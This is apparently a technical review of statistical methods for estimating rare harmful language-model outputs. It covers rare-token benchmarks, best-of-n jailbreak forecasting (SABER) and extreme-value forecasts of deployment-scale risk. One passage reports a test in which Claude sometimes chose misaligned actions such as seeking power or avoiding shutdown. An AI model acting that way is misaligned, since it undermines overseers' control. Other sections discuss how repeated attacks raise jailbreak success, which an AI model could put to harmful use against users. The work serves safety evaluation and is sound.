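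Even with 4.3 billion prompts, the reference probabilities are imprecise at the bottom of the range. Parulekar and Liu, who later used the same benchmark for their activation-splitting method GA-AMLS, calculate that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times, giving a relative standard error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Choosing tokens by their measured probability also favours those that happened to appear more often than expected. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of appearing often enough to enter the benchmark, and its reference value will then be more than double its true probability.

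### Correcting the estimates with the answers

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

R − ln R − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the input-search methods often returned.

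Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate x with a·xᶜ + b, where the constant b raises zero estimates to a small positive value so that their scores are finite. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss over the target tokens, separately for each method and kind of prompt. To score each token, they used a correction fitted without that token.

This correction hides some errors. If a method's estimates were all exactly 100 times too low, setting a to 100 would correct them and the method would get a perfect score. The corrected scores therefore measure how well a method's estimates track the true probabilities, but not how close the original estimates were.

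Parulekar and Liu point out that a real evaluation couldn't apply the correction, because fitting it requires the probabilities that the evaluator is trying to estimate. The evaluator could fit it on more common events, for which counting works, and assume that it also holds for rarer ones. The benchmark gives reasons to doubt this assumption, since QLD's overestimates grew towards the rarest tokens and input search often returned zero for those tokens. A correction fitted on common events would be too small for QLD, and it would turn every zero from input search into the same number.

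### A reference for tokens that never appear

Yang and colleagues use a much cheaper reference for one kind of event, that a given token appears somewhere in a sampled answer. A token can appear for the first time at only one position, so the probability that it appears is the sum of the probabilities that it first appears at each position. For a target token v and a two-token answer,

P(v appears) = P(first token is v) + P(first token is not v and second token is v)

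Suppose v has a probability of 1 in a billion as the first token. Otherwise the first token is A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The probability that v comes next is 2 in a billion after A and 10 in a billion after B. In billionths, the probability that v appears is

1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.2

An evaluator can get the same number from ordinary samples, even if none of them contains v. For each sample, the evaluator adds up the probabilities that the model gave to v at each position. A sample that starts with A scores 1 + 2 = 3, whatever its second token turns out to be, and one that starts with B scores 1 + 10 = 11. The average score is

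0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 11 = 6.2

For longer answers, the evaluator stops adding once v has appeared, so that repeats don't count twice:

reference = average over samples of Σ p(v | tokens so far), summed over positions before which v has not appeared

This first-hit identity is exact on average because, given the tokens so far, v comes next with the probability the model assigns to it. Replacing the yes/no outcome with that probability leaves the average unchanged and removes most of the noise. In the example, 10,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 0.6%, while counting appearances of v would take about 4 trillion samples to match that precision. The same samples also provide a reference for every other token in the vocabulary.

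The identity would not have helped Wu and Hilton. Under greedy decoding, the target token has a probability of either 0 or 1, so adding up probabilities would be the same as counting how often the target appears.

The reference and importance sampling both use the target model's token probabilities, although the reference doesn't use a proposal or importance weights. If the evaluator computes those probabilities at the wrong temperature, for instance, the reference and the estimate can give the same wrong number. Counting a few common tokens in the real system's output would reveal such a mistake.

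### The test suite and its reference errors

Yang and colleagues' 319 test events are 246 single-token events, 63 based on a profanity classifier and ten that require three different tokens. For single tokens, they computed the reference probabilities from about a million samples for each model and answer length. The rarest token in 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small has a probability of 4 in a billion, estimated with a relative standard error of 0.74%. The rarest Gemma-2 token has a probability of about 1 in a billion, with a relative standard error of 1.32%.

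The references are less precise for the other events. With three required tokens, the identity replaces only the draw of the last one, and most samples contribute nothing because the other two have to appear first. The errors for the rarest such events were 7% when the order mattered and 9% when it didn't. For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues counted occurrences, and the errors at the strictest threshold reached 15% for GPT-2 Small and 18% for Gemma-2, although these events are far more common than the rarest tokens. So the reference gets less precise as the event becomes more like something a judge would decide.

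The suite showed that Dorman and colleagues' Markov chains failed on rare tokens, even though such chains can pass the Gelman–Rubin check. Yang and colleagues ran the chains with the same set of tilts for every event, so better tuning might have helped.

### Measuring the error of repeated runs

Yang and colleagues run each estimator many times on the same event and compute

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|

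for each run. Their measure, the quantile log error, is the 95th percentile of these values. A quantile log error of 1 means that 95% of runs were within a factor of ten of the truth, and a run that returns zero counts as an infinite error. With 128 samples per estimate after training, Iterative Unalignment averaged 1.17 on 60 GPT-2 Small events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. On a typical event, then, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15.

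Relative mean squared error, the average of (estimate / true probability − 1)², is a more familiar measure, but it can make a bad estimator look good. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, while an estimate 100 times the true probability adds 9,801. If the large overestimates are rare, a limited number of runs may contain none. Yang and colleagues saw this with a token whose probability was around 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates for that token were the worst in the comparison and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement over plain sampling when measured by relative mean squared error.

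The earlier two-route example shows how large the effect can be. In that example, 99.5% of runs gave an estimate ten times too low, and the rest gave one about 180 times too high. The true relative mean squared error is about 160, not much better than the 200 for plain sampling. But a tester who does 100 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no overestimate and measuring an error of only 0.81. The quantile log error is about 1.03 whether or not an overestimate appears, which correctly shows that the estimator is usually off by a factor of ten, but it excludes the worst 5% of runs and so misses the size of the rare overestimates.

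### How the score picks the winner

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score estimates of zero without first correcting them. For a true probability p and an estimate x, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ₚˣ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when x is zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error add about the same amount to the loss whether the event is common or rare. An optional extra factor gives rarer events more weight. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

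The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If we ignore ε, the loss at α = 1.5 is 3.0 for an estimate that is ten times too low or ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss is the same as Itakura–Saito, which gives 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a token with probability one in 10 million has a loss of about 330 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2.

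The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton's results are in the first column of numbers, and Parulekar and Liu's are in the other two. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Itakura–Saito, corrected estimates | α = 1.5, raw estimates | α = 2, raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input search with a Markov chain | **1.48** | 380 | 279,000 |
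| Input search position by position | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | **857** |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | **28** | 4,547 |

A different method does best on each score. Input search does best only when the correction raises its estimates of zero. Without the correction, GA-AMLS does best when underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, and QLD, which tends to overestimate, does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its results and may explain part of the change from the first column.

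GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 is less secure than the table suggests. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS nearly tied with QLD, at 51 against 54. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest references, it no longer beat QLD on every model, but it kept its lead when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

At α = 2, a few very low estimates dominate the averages, so the comparison depends mostly on how badly each method fails on its worst cases. On the four-layer model, hexadecimal prompts, one of the eight kinds, account for 98% of QLD's average loss and 77% of GA-AMLS's.

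Penalising underestimates more heavily makes sense for a safety decision, since they give false reassurance. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk and 1.5 for neutral comparisons. But a method can score best at a high α just by overestimating, even if its estimates are no more accurate than those of other methods. Testers should choose the score before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that favours a particular method.

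### Do results on tokens carry over to judged harm?

The behaviours that most worry safety researchers are likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions, unlike the events in these tests. A developer worried about a single token could just filter it out, as ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges.

Success on token events may not carry over to other kinds of event, mainly because token events have an unusually good surrogate to guide the search. For a single token, the surrogate in Iterative Unalignment is the target's own log-probability. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose informative surrogates to isolate the problem of learning a proposal. They also tested a proposal trained for the token "connect" on events that also required other tokens or that accepted alternatives to "connect". The errors grew as the event moved further from what the surrogate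 measured. A harmful answer as defined by a judge has no such obvious surrogate, so the mismatch could be much larger.

Token events can still be hard to estimate. A token can appear at many positions and after many different openings, so a proposal can miss important ways of producing it, just as it can with harmful answers. A method that fails on tokens even with a good surrogate is unlikely to do better on judged harm with a worse one. Failing a known-answer test is therefore stronger evidence about a method's performance on judged harm than passing it is.

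The estimators can handle events defined by a judge's verdict. Wu and Hilton give the example of defining "the model writes buggy code" by whether GPT-4 answers yes when asked if the code contains bugs. But evaluators lack a precise reference probability for such events. The first-hit identity works because the model directly provides the probability that the next token completes the event. To get the same probability with a judge, an evaluator would need a verdict on the answer with every possible last token, or 50,257 verdicts per sample for GPT-2 Small. This would gain little, because the last token rarely decides whether an answer is harmful.

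Existing tests therefore cover harm identified by a judge at rates down to about 1 in 10,000, where Angell and colleagues could compare their estimates with plain counts. They also cover token events down to about 1 in a billion, but they don't cover extremely rare events that a judge has to identify.

An evaluator could partly fill this gap by building a target with a known rate of judged harm. For example, the target could give a fixed refusal all but one time in a million, and otherwise return an answer from a second, less safe model. If 2,000 samples show that the second model answers harmfully 20% of the time, the target's query risk is 2 in 10 million, with a relative standard error of about 4.5%. The evaluator can still compute the probability of every answer, so importance sampling works on this target, though using the second model as the proposal would not test whether the estimator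 can find rare harm. The test would cover full-length answers and a real judge, but all the harm would come from one planted source, and a real model's rare harmful answers may be harder to find.

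## How far can forecasts of best-of-n and deployment-scale risk be trusted?

The query risk of one prompt isn't enough to predict how a model will behave in use, because an attacker can repeat a request thousands of times and users send prompts that no evaluator has tried. Testing at that scale is usually too expensive, so researchers extrapolate from smaller samples. Some forecasts extrapolate to more attempts at each request (the "best-of-n" setting, in which one success is enough), and others to more distinct queries.

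### Equal averages, unequal risks

Sets of requests with the same average success rate can differ widely in ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts. If every request succeeds 1% of the time, ASR@100 is 63%, but if a tenth of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, it is only about 10%. With more attempts, the first figure approaches 100% while the second stays at about 10%.

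The ranking of two attacks can change for the same reason. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by 15 attempts.

### Success within k attempts

If an evaluator records n attempts at a request and c of them succeed, the obvious estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed success rate in place of the true one. This estimate is too low on average, sometimes by a great deal. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. But 100 recorded attempts contain no success 90% of the time, and the formula returns zero. In the other 10% of cases it returns practically 100%, so its average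 is about 9.5%.

For k up to n there is an unbiased estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for measuring how often a model writes working code:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the recorded attempts have the same distribution as k fresh ones. With one success in 100 attempts and k = 50, the estimator gives 50%, since half of the possible choices include the success, while the obvious formula gives 39.5%.

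When k = n, the only possible subset of k attempts is the full set, so the estimator returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. When k > n, no unbiased estimator exists, because the expected value of anything computed from n attempts is a polynomial in the success rate of degree at most n, while the chance of success within k attempts has degree k. A forecast for more attempts than the evaluator recorded therefore needs an assumption about how success rates vary between requests.

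### SABER

Feng and colleagues assume that the success rates follow a Beta distribution across requests, and that attempts at the same request are independent. They call their method SABER. Averaging the failure probability (1 − θ)^N over a Beta(α, β) distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls as a power of N. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by 10^(−α), so a larger α means that risk grows faster. (The paper states the reverse at one point, but its formula is clear.)

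One of the paper's simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average success rate is 0.4/4.4, so ASR@1 is 9%. At 1,000 attempts, the unsuccessful share is 1.69 × 1,000^(−0.4), or 0.107, so ASR@1,000 is about 89%. Under the Beta distribution, ASR@100 is 74%. It would be above 99.9% if every request had the average rate of 9%, but many requests have far lower rates and need many more attempts. ASR reaches 95% after about 6,600 attempts and 99% only after about 370,000.

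To estimate α and β, the evaluator makes n attempts at each request and chooses the values that make the observed success counts most probable. The probability of k successes in n attempts is beta-binomial:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the constant that scales a Beta distribution to a total probability of one. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed rates would treat 0 successes in 100 as a true rate of zero, although a request with a rate of 1% gives that result 37% of the time.

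Feng and colleagues got their best results from an "anchored" version, which starts from the observed ASR@n and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 74% of requests have succeeded by 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90%. An α of 0.3 would give 87% and an α of 0.5 would give 92%, so a tenfold extrapolation from a good starting point is not very sensitive to errors in α.

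### The test at 1,000 attempts

The test used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each combination, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then predicted it from 100 attempts per request.

The paper gives the average error as 1.66 percentage points in its abstract, 1.25 in its introduction, and 1.8 in a later passage that seems to describe the same setting. The 12 individual results average 1.66, so that is the figure to use. The obvious formula, applied to each request and averaged, was off by 12.04 points.

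Some of these forecasts were easy, since the true ASR@1,000 was above 99% in three of the 12 combinations. The largest error was about 6 points, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, a tendency that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. This is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate because it understates the risk. The evidence supports extrapolating about tenfold, to 1,000 attempts, for the same requests, attack and judge.

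### Independent attempts and a stable judge

Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a fresh draw of the prompt's wording, the model's answer and the judge's verdict. Attempts that share a wording are not independent. Suppose a tenth of a request's possible wordings get a harmful answer half the time, and the rest never do. The probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 99.4% if the wording is drawn anew each time, but 10% if all the attempts use one randomly chosen wording, although the average success rate per attempt is 5% in both cases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from failures, and a forecast based on independent attempts may then be much too low.

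Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of counting as a success within 1,000 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. The gap between judges was smaller in SABER's own data, where one attack on Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR@1,000 of 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. The corresponding fitted values of α were 0.81 and 0.54, so the growth rate that SABER estimates depends on the judge as well as the model.

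### The requests that hold out

At large N, the growth of attack success rate (ASR) depends on the requests with the lowest success rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that a power law in the number of attempts appears only if the distribution of success rates across requests follows a power law near zero. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, so the slower overall curve comes from a few very resistant requests. Llama 3 8B had no such group in their data. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, and ASR rose faster than any power law.

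Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law more generally. In tests on five open models with up to 400 harmful requests each, the success rates looked log-normal (their logarithms followed a bell curve) rather than Beta. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely low rates than a Beta, so the exponent rises slowly with N, and a forecast with a fixed exponent eventually comes out too low. Most of SABER's errors are in the same direction, though Biroli mainly varied the prompts in a different way.

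Biroli's model predicted success at 10,000 prompt variations, with one answer each, from data on 100 variations. The fit used 300 answers to each of those 100, or 30,000 per request, which makes the extrapolation smaller than it sounds.

The choice between the two distributions matters most for predicting how many attempts it would take to reach a target level of success. A log-normal distribution that roughly matches the earlier Beta example at 100 and 1,000 attempts reaches 99% after about 60,000 attempts instead of 370,000. Feng and colleagues tested such predictions for a 95% target in three cases, and the predictions were off by 4%, 19% and 12%. However, they extrapolated only a short way, from 200 attempts to true values between 223 and 484.

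Both curves must eventually reach 100%, because neither distribution allows a success rate of exactly zero. The true ASR may not reach 100%, for example if a filter blocks every answer to a certain request and so keeps its success rate at zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied SABER's model to new data and found that a single Beta distribution didn't fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100 attempts. The paper therefore added a separate group of requests with a success rate of zero, an extension that Feng and colleagues also describe. If that group makes up a share π of the requests, ASR levels off at 1 − π.

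The hard part is estimating π. Suppose 30% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts. If their success rate is zero, ASR will stay at 70% however many attempts are made. If it is 1 in 100,000, ASR will still be only 70.3% at 1,000 attempts, but almost 100% at a million. A request with that rate has a 99.9% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart from the recorded attempts. Any ceiling in a fitted curve therefore comes mostly from the assumed shape of the distribution.

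### From more attempts to more queries

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a different kind of growth, from a small evaluation set to a large number of deployed queries. Their main target is the worst-query risk, the highest query risk among n queries. The worst of 100,000 queries will usually be riskier than the worst of 1,000, and they forecast how much riskier.

Jones and colleagues convert each query's risk p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail thins out exponentially, so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in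 the evaluation set and extend it to the score that one query in n should exceed.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose one evaluation query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻³. The exponent goes from −4 to −3, so it is multiplied by 0.75. Another tenfold increase takes it to −2.25 and the next to −1.69, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^(−1.69), or about 2%. If the riskiest evaluation query had a risk of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the same calculation would give about 6%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues note that it remains sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

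The theory doesn't show how many queries are needed for the approximation to hold. In an evaluation set of 100, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which is not very extreme. The theory also doesn't show that the Gumbel type is the right one of the three. Jones and colleagues motivate that choice by analogy with the regular way models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

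### What the Anthropic forecasts got right

For the misuse tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models, drawing evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and using them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

In most of these tests, the researchers used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, written in advance, as a stand-in for query risk, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much compute. A model can convey the same information in many other ways, so this probability may be tiny for a query that often gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues make this criticism too, and suggest using estimates from importance sampling instead.

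On this proxy, 72% of the extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. The extreme-value method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

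Anthropic's summary of the research highlights a more favourable result, that 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Larger evaluation sets help. With 1,000 queries, the average error in forecasting the worst of 90,000 was a factor of 16.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. If the query risks are p₁, …, pₙ, this is

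1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, again for the fixed sentences.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to query risk itself. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in the answer, which is a crude way to judge it. For deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries, forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst deployed query would be no riskier than the worst one in the evaluation set gave an average error of a factor of 3. These results are much better than those for the fixed sentences, but the probabilities were also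 much higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

In a further test, Claude chose between two actions, one of them misaligned (such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown), under 100,000 different system prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller when no evaluation prompt had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the log-normal method had a slightly smaller absolute error.

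The largest deployments in the worst-query tests were 900 times the size of the evaluation set, and no test has covered more than about a thousandfold extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, although Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that a small set of tasks predicts their worst case on a large one. It uses the same forecasting method, for the first time outside language-model behaviour.

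### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen queries from importance-sampling estimates, without fitting an extreme-value distribution. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

F(τ) is estimated as the share of evaluation queries at or below τ. The data were 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 queries in all. Forecasts from a random 30% of the queries closely matched the results for the other 70%.

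This method assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the riskiest one in the evaluation set. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Yet by the rule of three, as many as 0.13% of all queries could exceed τ, in which case a set of about 5,400 new queries would almost certainly include at least one that does. If a single evaluation query exceeded τ, the forecast for those 5,400 queries would be 90% instead of zero.

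The random split also made the test easier than forecasting for new requests. It appears to have divided the rewordings individually, so nearly every query in the larger part was a rewording of a request that the smaller part also contained. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of known requests, which are useful because wording strongly affects whether a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples each for 100 of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The original wording produced a harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the wording with the highest estimated risk did so for 61%.

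Both parts of the data consist of estimates, which is a problem when the goal is to estimate a maximum. In the earlier two-route example, one run in 200 gave an estimate about 180 times too high. Among 5,400 queries with that fault, about 27 would have such estimates, and the apparent worst query would probably be one of them. The evaluation set would contain the same kind of error in the same proportion, so the forecast and the outcome would still agree. An evaluator can guard against this by drawing fresh samples for the queries with the highest estimates.

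### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the model they are testing, such as one from before safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use such a version to forecast how often the tested model complies with a harmful request. At every token, they mix the two models' scores for the possible next tokens, giving the tested model a share s that ranges from 0 (only the less safe model) to 1 (only the tested model). They measure the compliance rate at values of s where compliance is fairly common. On a logarithmic scale, the rates below 50% fell roughly in a straight line as s increased, so they extend that line to s = 1.

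If the rate is 10% at s = 0.5 and 1% at s = 0.6, the line reaches one in a million at s = 1. With 100 answers at each point, the 1% rate would come from a single hit, and two hits instead of one would raise the forecast about 30-fold. The procedure also stops at the first mixture with no hits, so the last points it keeps tend to be ones whose measured rates came out high by chance. This flattens the line and raises the forecast.

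Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests with which the model had not complied in 100 attempts. The method had to separate requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. They scored it by the probability that a request from the first group gets a higher forecast than one from the second. The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model as the proposal distribution, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

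A ranking score doesn't measure the error in the probabilities, since it would be the same if every forecast were 100 times too high. The test shows that the method can identify which requests are riskier, but not that its probability for any one request is right. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. It could bend, for example, because of a rare kind of harmful answer that the less safe model doesn't share.

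### What the future queries must be like

| Forecast | Furthest test | Assumption about future queries |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | From 100 to 1,000 attempts per request | The same mix of requests, attacked in the same way |
| Extreme-value fit | From 100–1,000 queries to 90,000 (500,000 for aggregate risk) | The same source as the evaluation queries, with a tail that continues the trend of the ten riskiest |
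| Observed distribution of query risks | From about 2,300 queries to 5,400 | The same source, with no important risks above the highest one in the evaluation set |
| Extrapolation between model versions | Ranking requests by whether they succeed in 100,000 attempts | None beyond the prompts tested, and a new prompt needs its own forecast |

A small change in the source of the queries can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose the evaluation queries have an average risk of 1 in 10 million, so a million similar queries have about a 10% chance of producing a harmful output. If one deployed query in 1,000 comes from a new kind of user whose queries have an average risk of 1 in 1,000, that chance rises to 67%. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries from the original source would contain none of these riskier queries, and fitting a better curve or drawing more samples per query would not reveal them.

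Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and they suggest building evaluation sets from earlier usage or a small beta test. But they also note that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it. They propose repeating the forecast during deployment, when the developer can see the actual queries. OpenAI addresses the mismatch by simulating deployment with realistic prompts. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), that approach estimates how common a behaviour is but loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

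## How can simulation-based calibration be applied to language-model evaluations?

SBC needs a true value, data simulated from it, and a sampler that tries to recover the value from the data. These four kinds of evaluation fit that description to different degrees:

| Evaluation | True value | Data | Draws it is ranked among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model of success counts | Parameters drawn from the prior | Simulated counts | Posterior draws |
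| Sampler of answers that contain a rare event | An answer from the model | The fact that the event occurred | The sampler's answers |
| Plain endpoint | An answer from a trusted copy | None | The endpoint's answers |
| Importance sampling | An answer from the model | The fact that the event occurred | Proposal answers, resampled by weight |

Researchers have published SBC and closely related tests for Bayesian models. The procedures below for the other three kinds follow from the theory of SBC, not from published applications.

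### Bayesian models of evaluation counts

SBC applies directly to Bayesian models of evaluation data, which already have a prior, a likelihood and a sampler. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models, treats the number of correct answers in each domain as binomial. The domains' success rates come from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a domain with few questions also uses results from the others. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, AI models tended to pass or fail a given task on every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which gives each observed count its own success rate, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial.

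Luettgau and colleagues check the fit by running four Markov chains and confirming that they agree, that the effective sample size is large and that the software reports few or no numerical failures. HiBayES's built-in list of checks, *Checkers*, adds cross-validation and a posterior predictive check. Neither the paper nor the list includes SBC.

Agreement between chains shows that they have converged to the same distribution, but it may be the wrong one. If the code counted every answer twice, as in the earlier query-risk example, all four chains would agree on a posterior that is too narrow. SBC would expose the error. But SBC requires a complete model, because a tester can't simulate a parameter that has no prior, and the printed GAIA model gives no prior for the average task effect.

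Stable estimates aren't evidence of calibration either, since a sampler that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the data regime than bootstrap estimates, but this alone doesn't show that the hierarchical models were calibrated.

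### What a published test covered

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* gives the clearest published example of SBC applied to a model of language-model behaviour. The model covers choices between uncertain options, not harmful answers. It estimates an agent's beliefs and utilities, and how closely the agent's choices follow expected utility.

Each parameter passed SBC, yet the data contained little information about the beliefs and utilities, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. An evaluation can be well calibrated and still uninformative, since a correct posterior stays almost as wide as the prior when the data do little to constrain the parameters.

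The SBC run used a prior for the sensitivity parameter with a median of 1 and 90% of its probability between 0.19 and 5.18. To analyse GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices about insurance claims, the paper switched to a prior with a median of about 20 and a 90% range of about 6 to 69. The ranges don't overlap, so passing SBC is weak evidence about how the sampler behaves in that analysis.

Some Bayesian evaluations hardly need SBC. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, gives each prompt its own Beta posterior, which software can sample exactly. The code that combines the posteriors could still contain an error, for instance when it counts the prompts with a success rate above 0.9. To check for this, a tester can rank that count, breaking ties at random because counts are whole numbers.

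### A calibration exercise for attack success rates

There seems to be no published SBC test of a model of attack success rates. SABER's beta-binomial model is simple enough to show how one would work. The exercise below uses 159 requests and 100 attempts at each, as in SABER's main experiment:

1. Draw α and β from a prior. Feng and colleagues report that real attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2. Log-normal priors could put 95% of the probability for α between 0.15 and 1.07, and for β between 0.5 and 7.9.
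2. Draw a success rate for each request from Beta(α, β), then simulate the number of successes in 100 attempts.
3. Compute the true ASR@1,000 from α and β, using SABER's exact formula.
4. Fit the model to the counts by MCMC, thin the output to 99 draws of α and β, and compute ASR@1,000 for each draw.
5. Record the rank of the true ASR@1,000 among the 99, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

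The tester should also rank α, β and the likelihood.

Suppose the fitting code drops every request with no successes, perhaps because it treats zeros as missing data. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the true ASR@1,000 is 89%, and about 42 of the 159 requests have no success in 100 attempts. Matching the mean and variance of the remaining success rates gives α ≈ 0.67 and an ASR@1,000 of about 97%. A Bayesian fit would also overestimate ASR@1,000, and its posterior would be only a few percentage points wide, so the true value would fall below nearly all the draws and the ranks would cluster near zero.

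The tester also has to decide which ASR@1,000 to treat as the true value. The formula gives the value for the whole population of requests that Beta(α, β) describes. If the claim concerns only these 159 requests, the true value is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^1,000 over their simulated success rates θ. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the two values differ by about 2 percentage points in a typical replicate.

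To get posterior draws of the value for the 159 requests, the code must also draw a success rate for each request, from Beta(α + k, β + 100 − k) if the request had k successes. At α = 0.4 and β = 4, a request with no successes still has a 61% chance of at least one success in 1,000 new attempts. Ranking the true value for the 159 requests among draws of the population value can make correct code fail the check.

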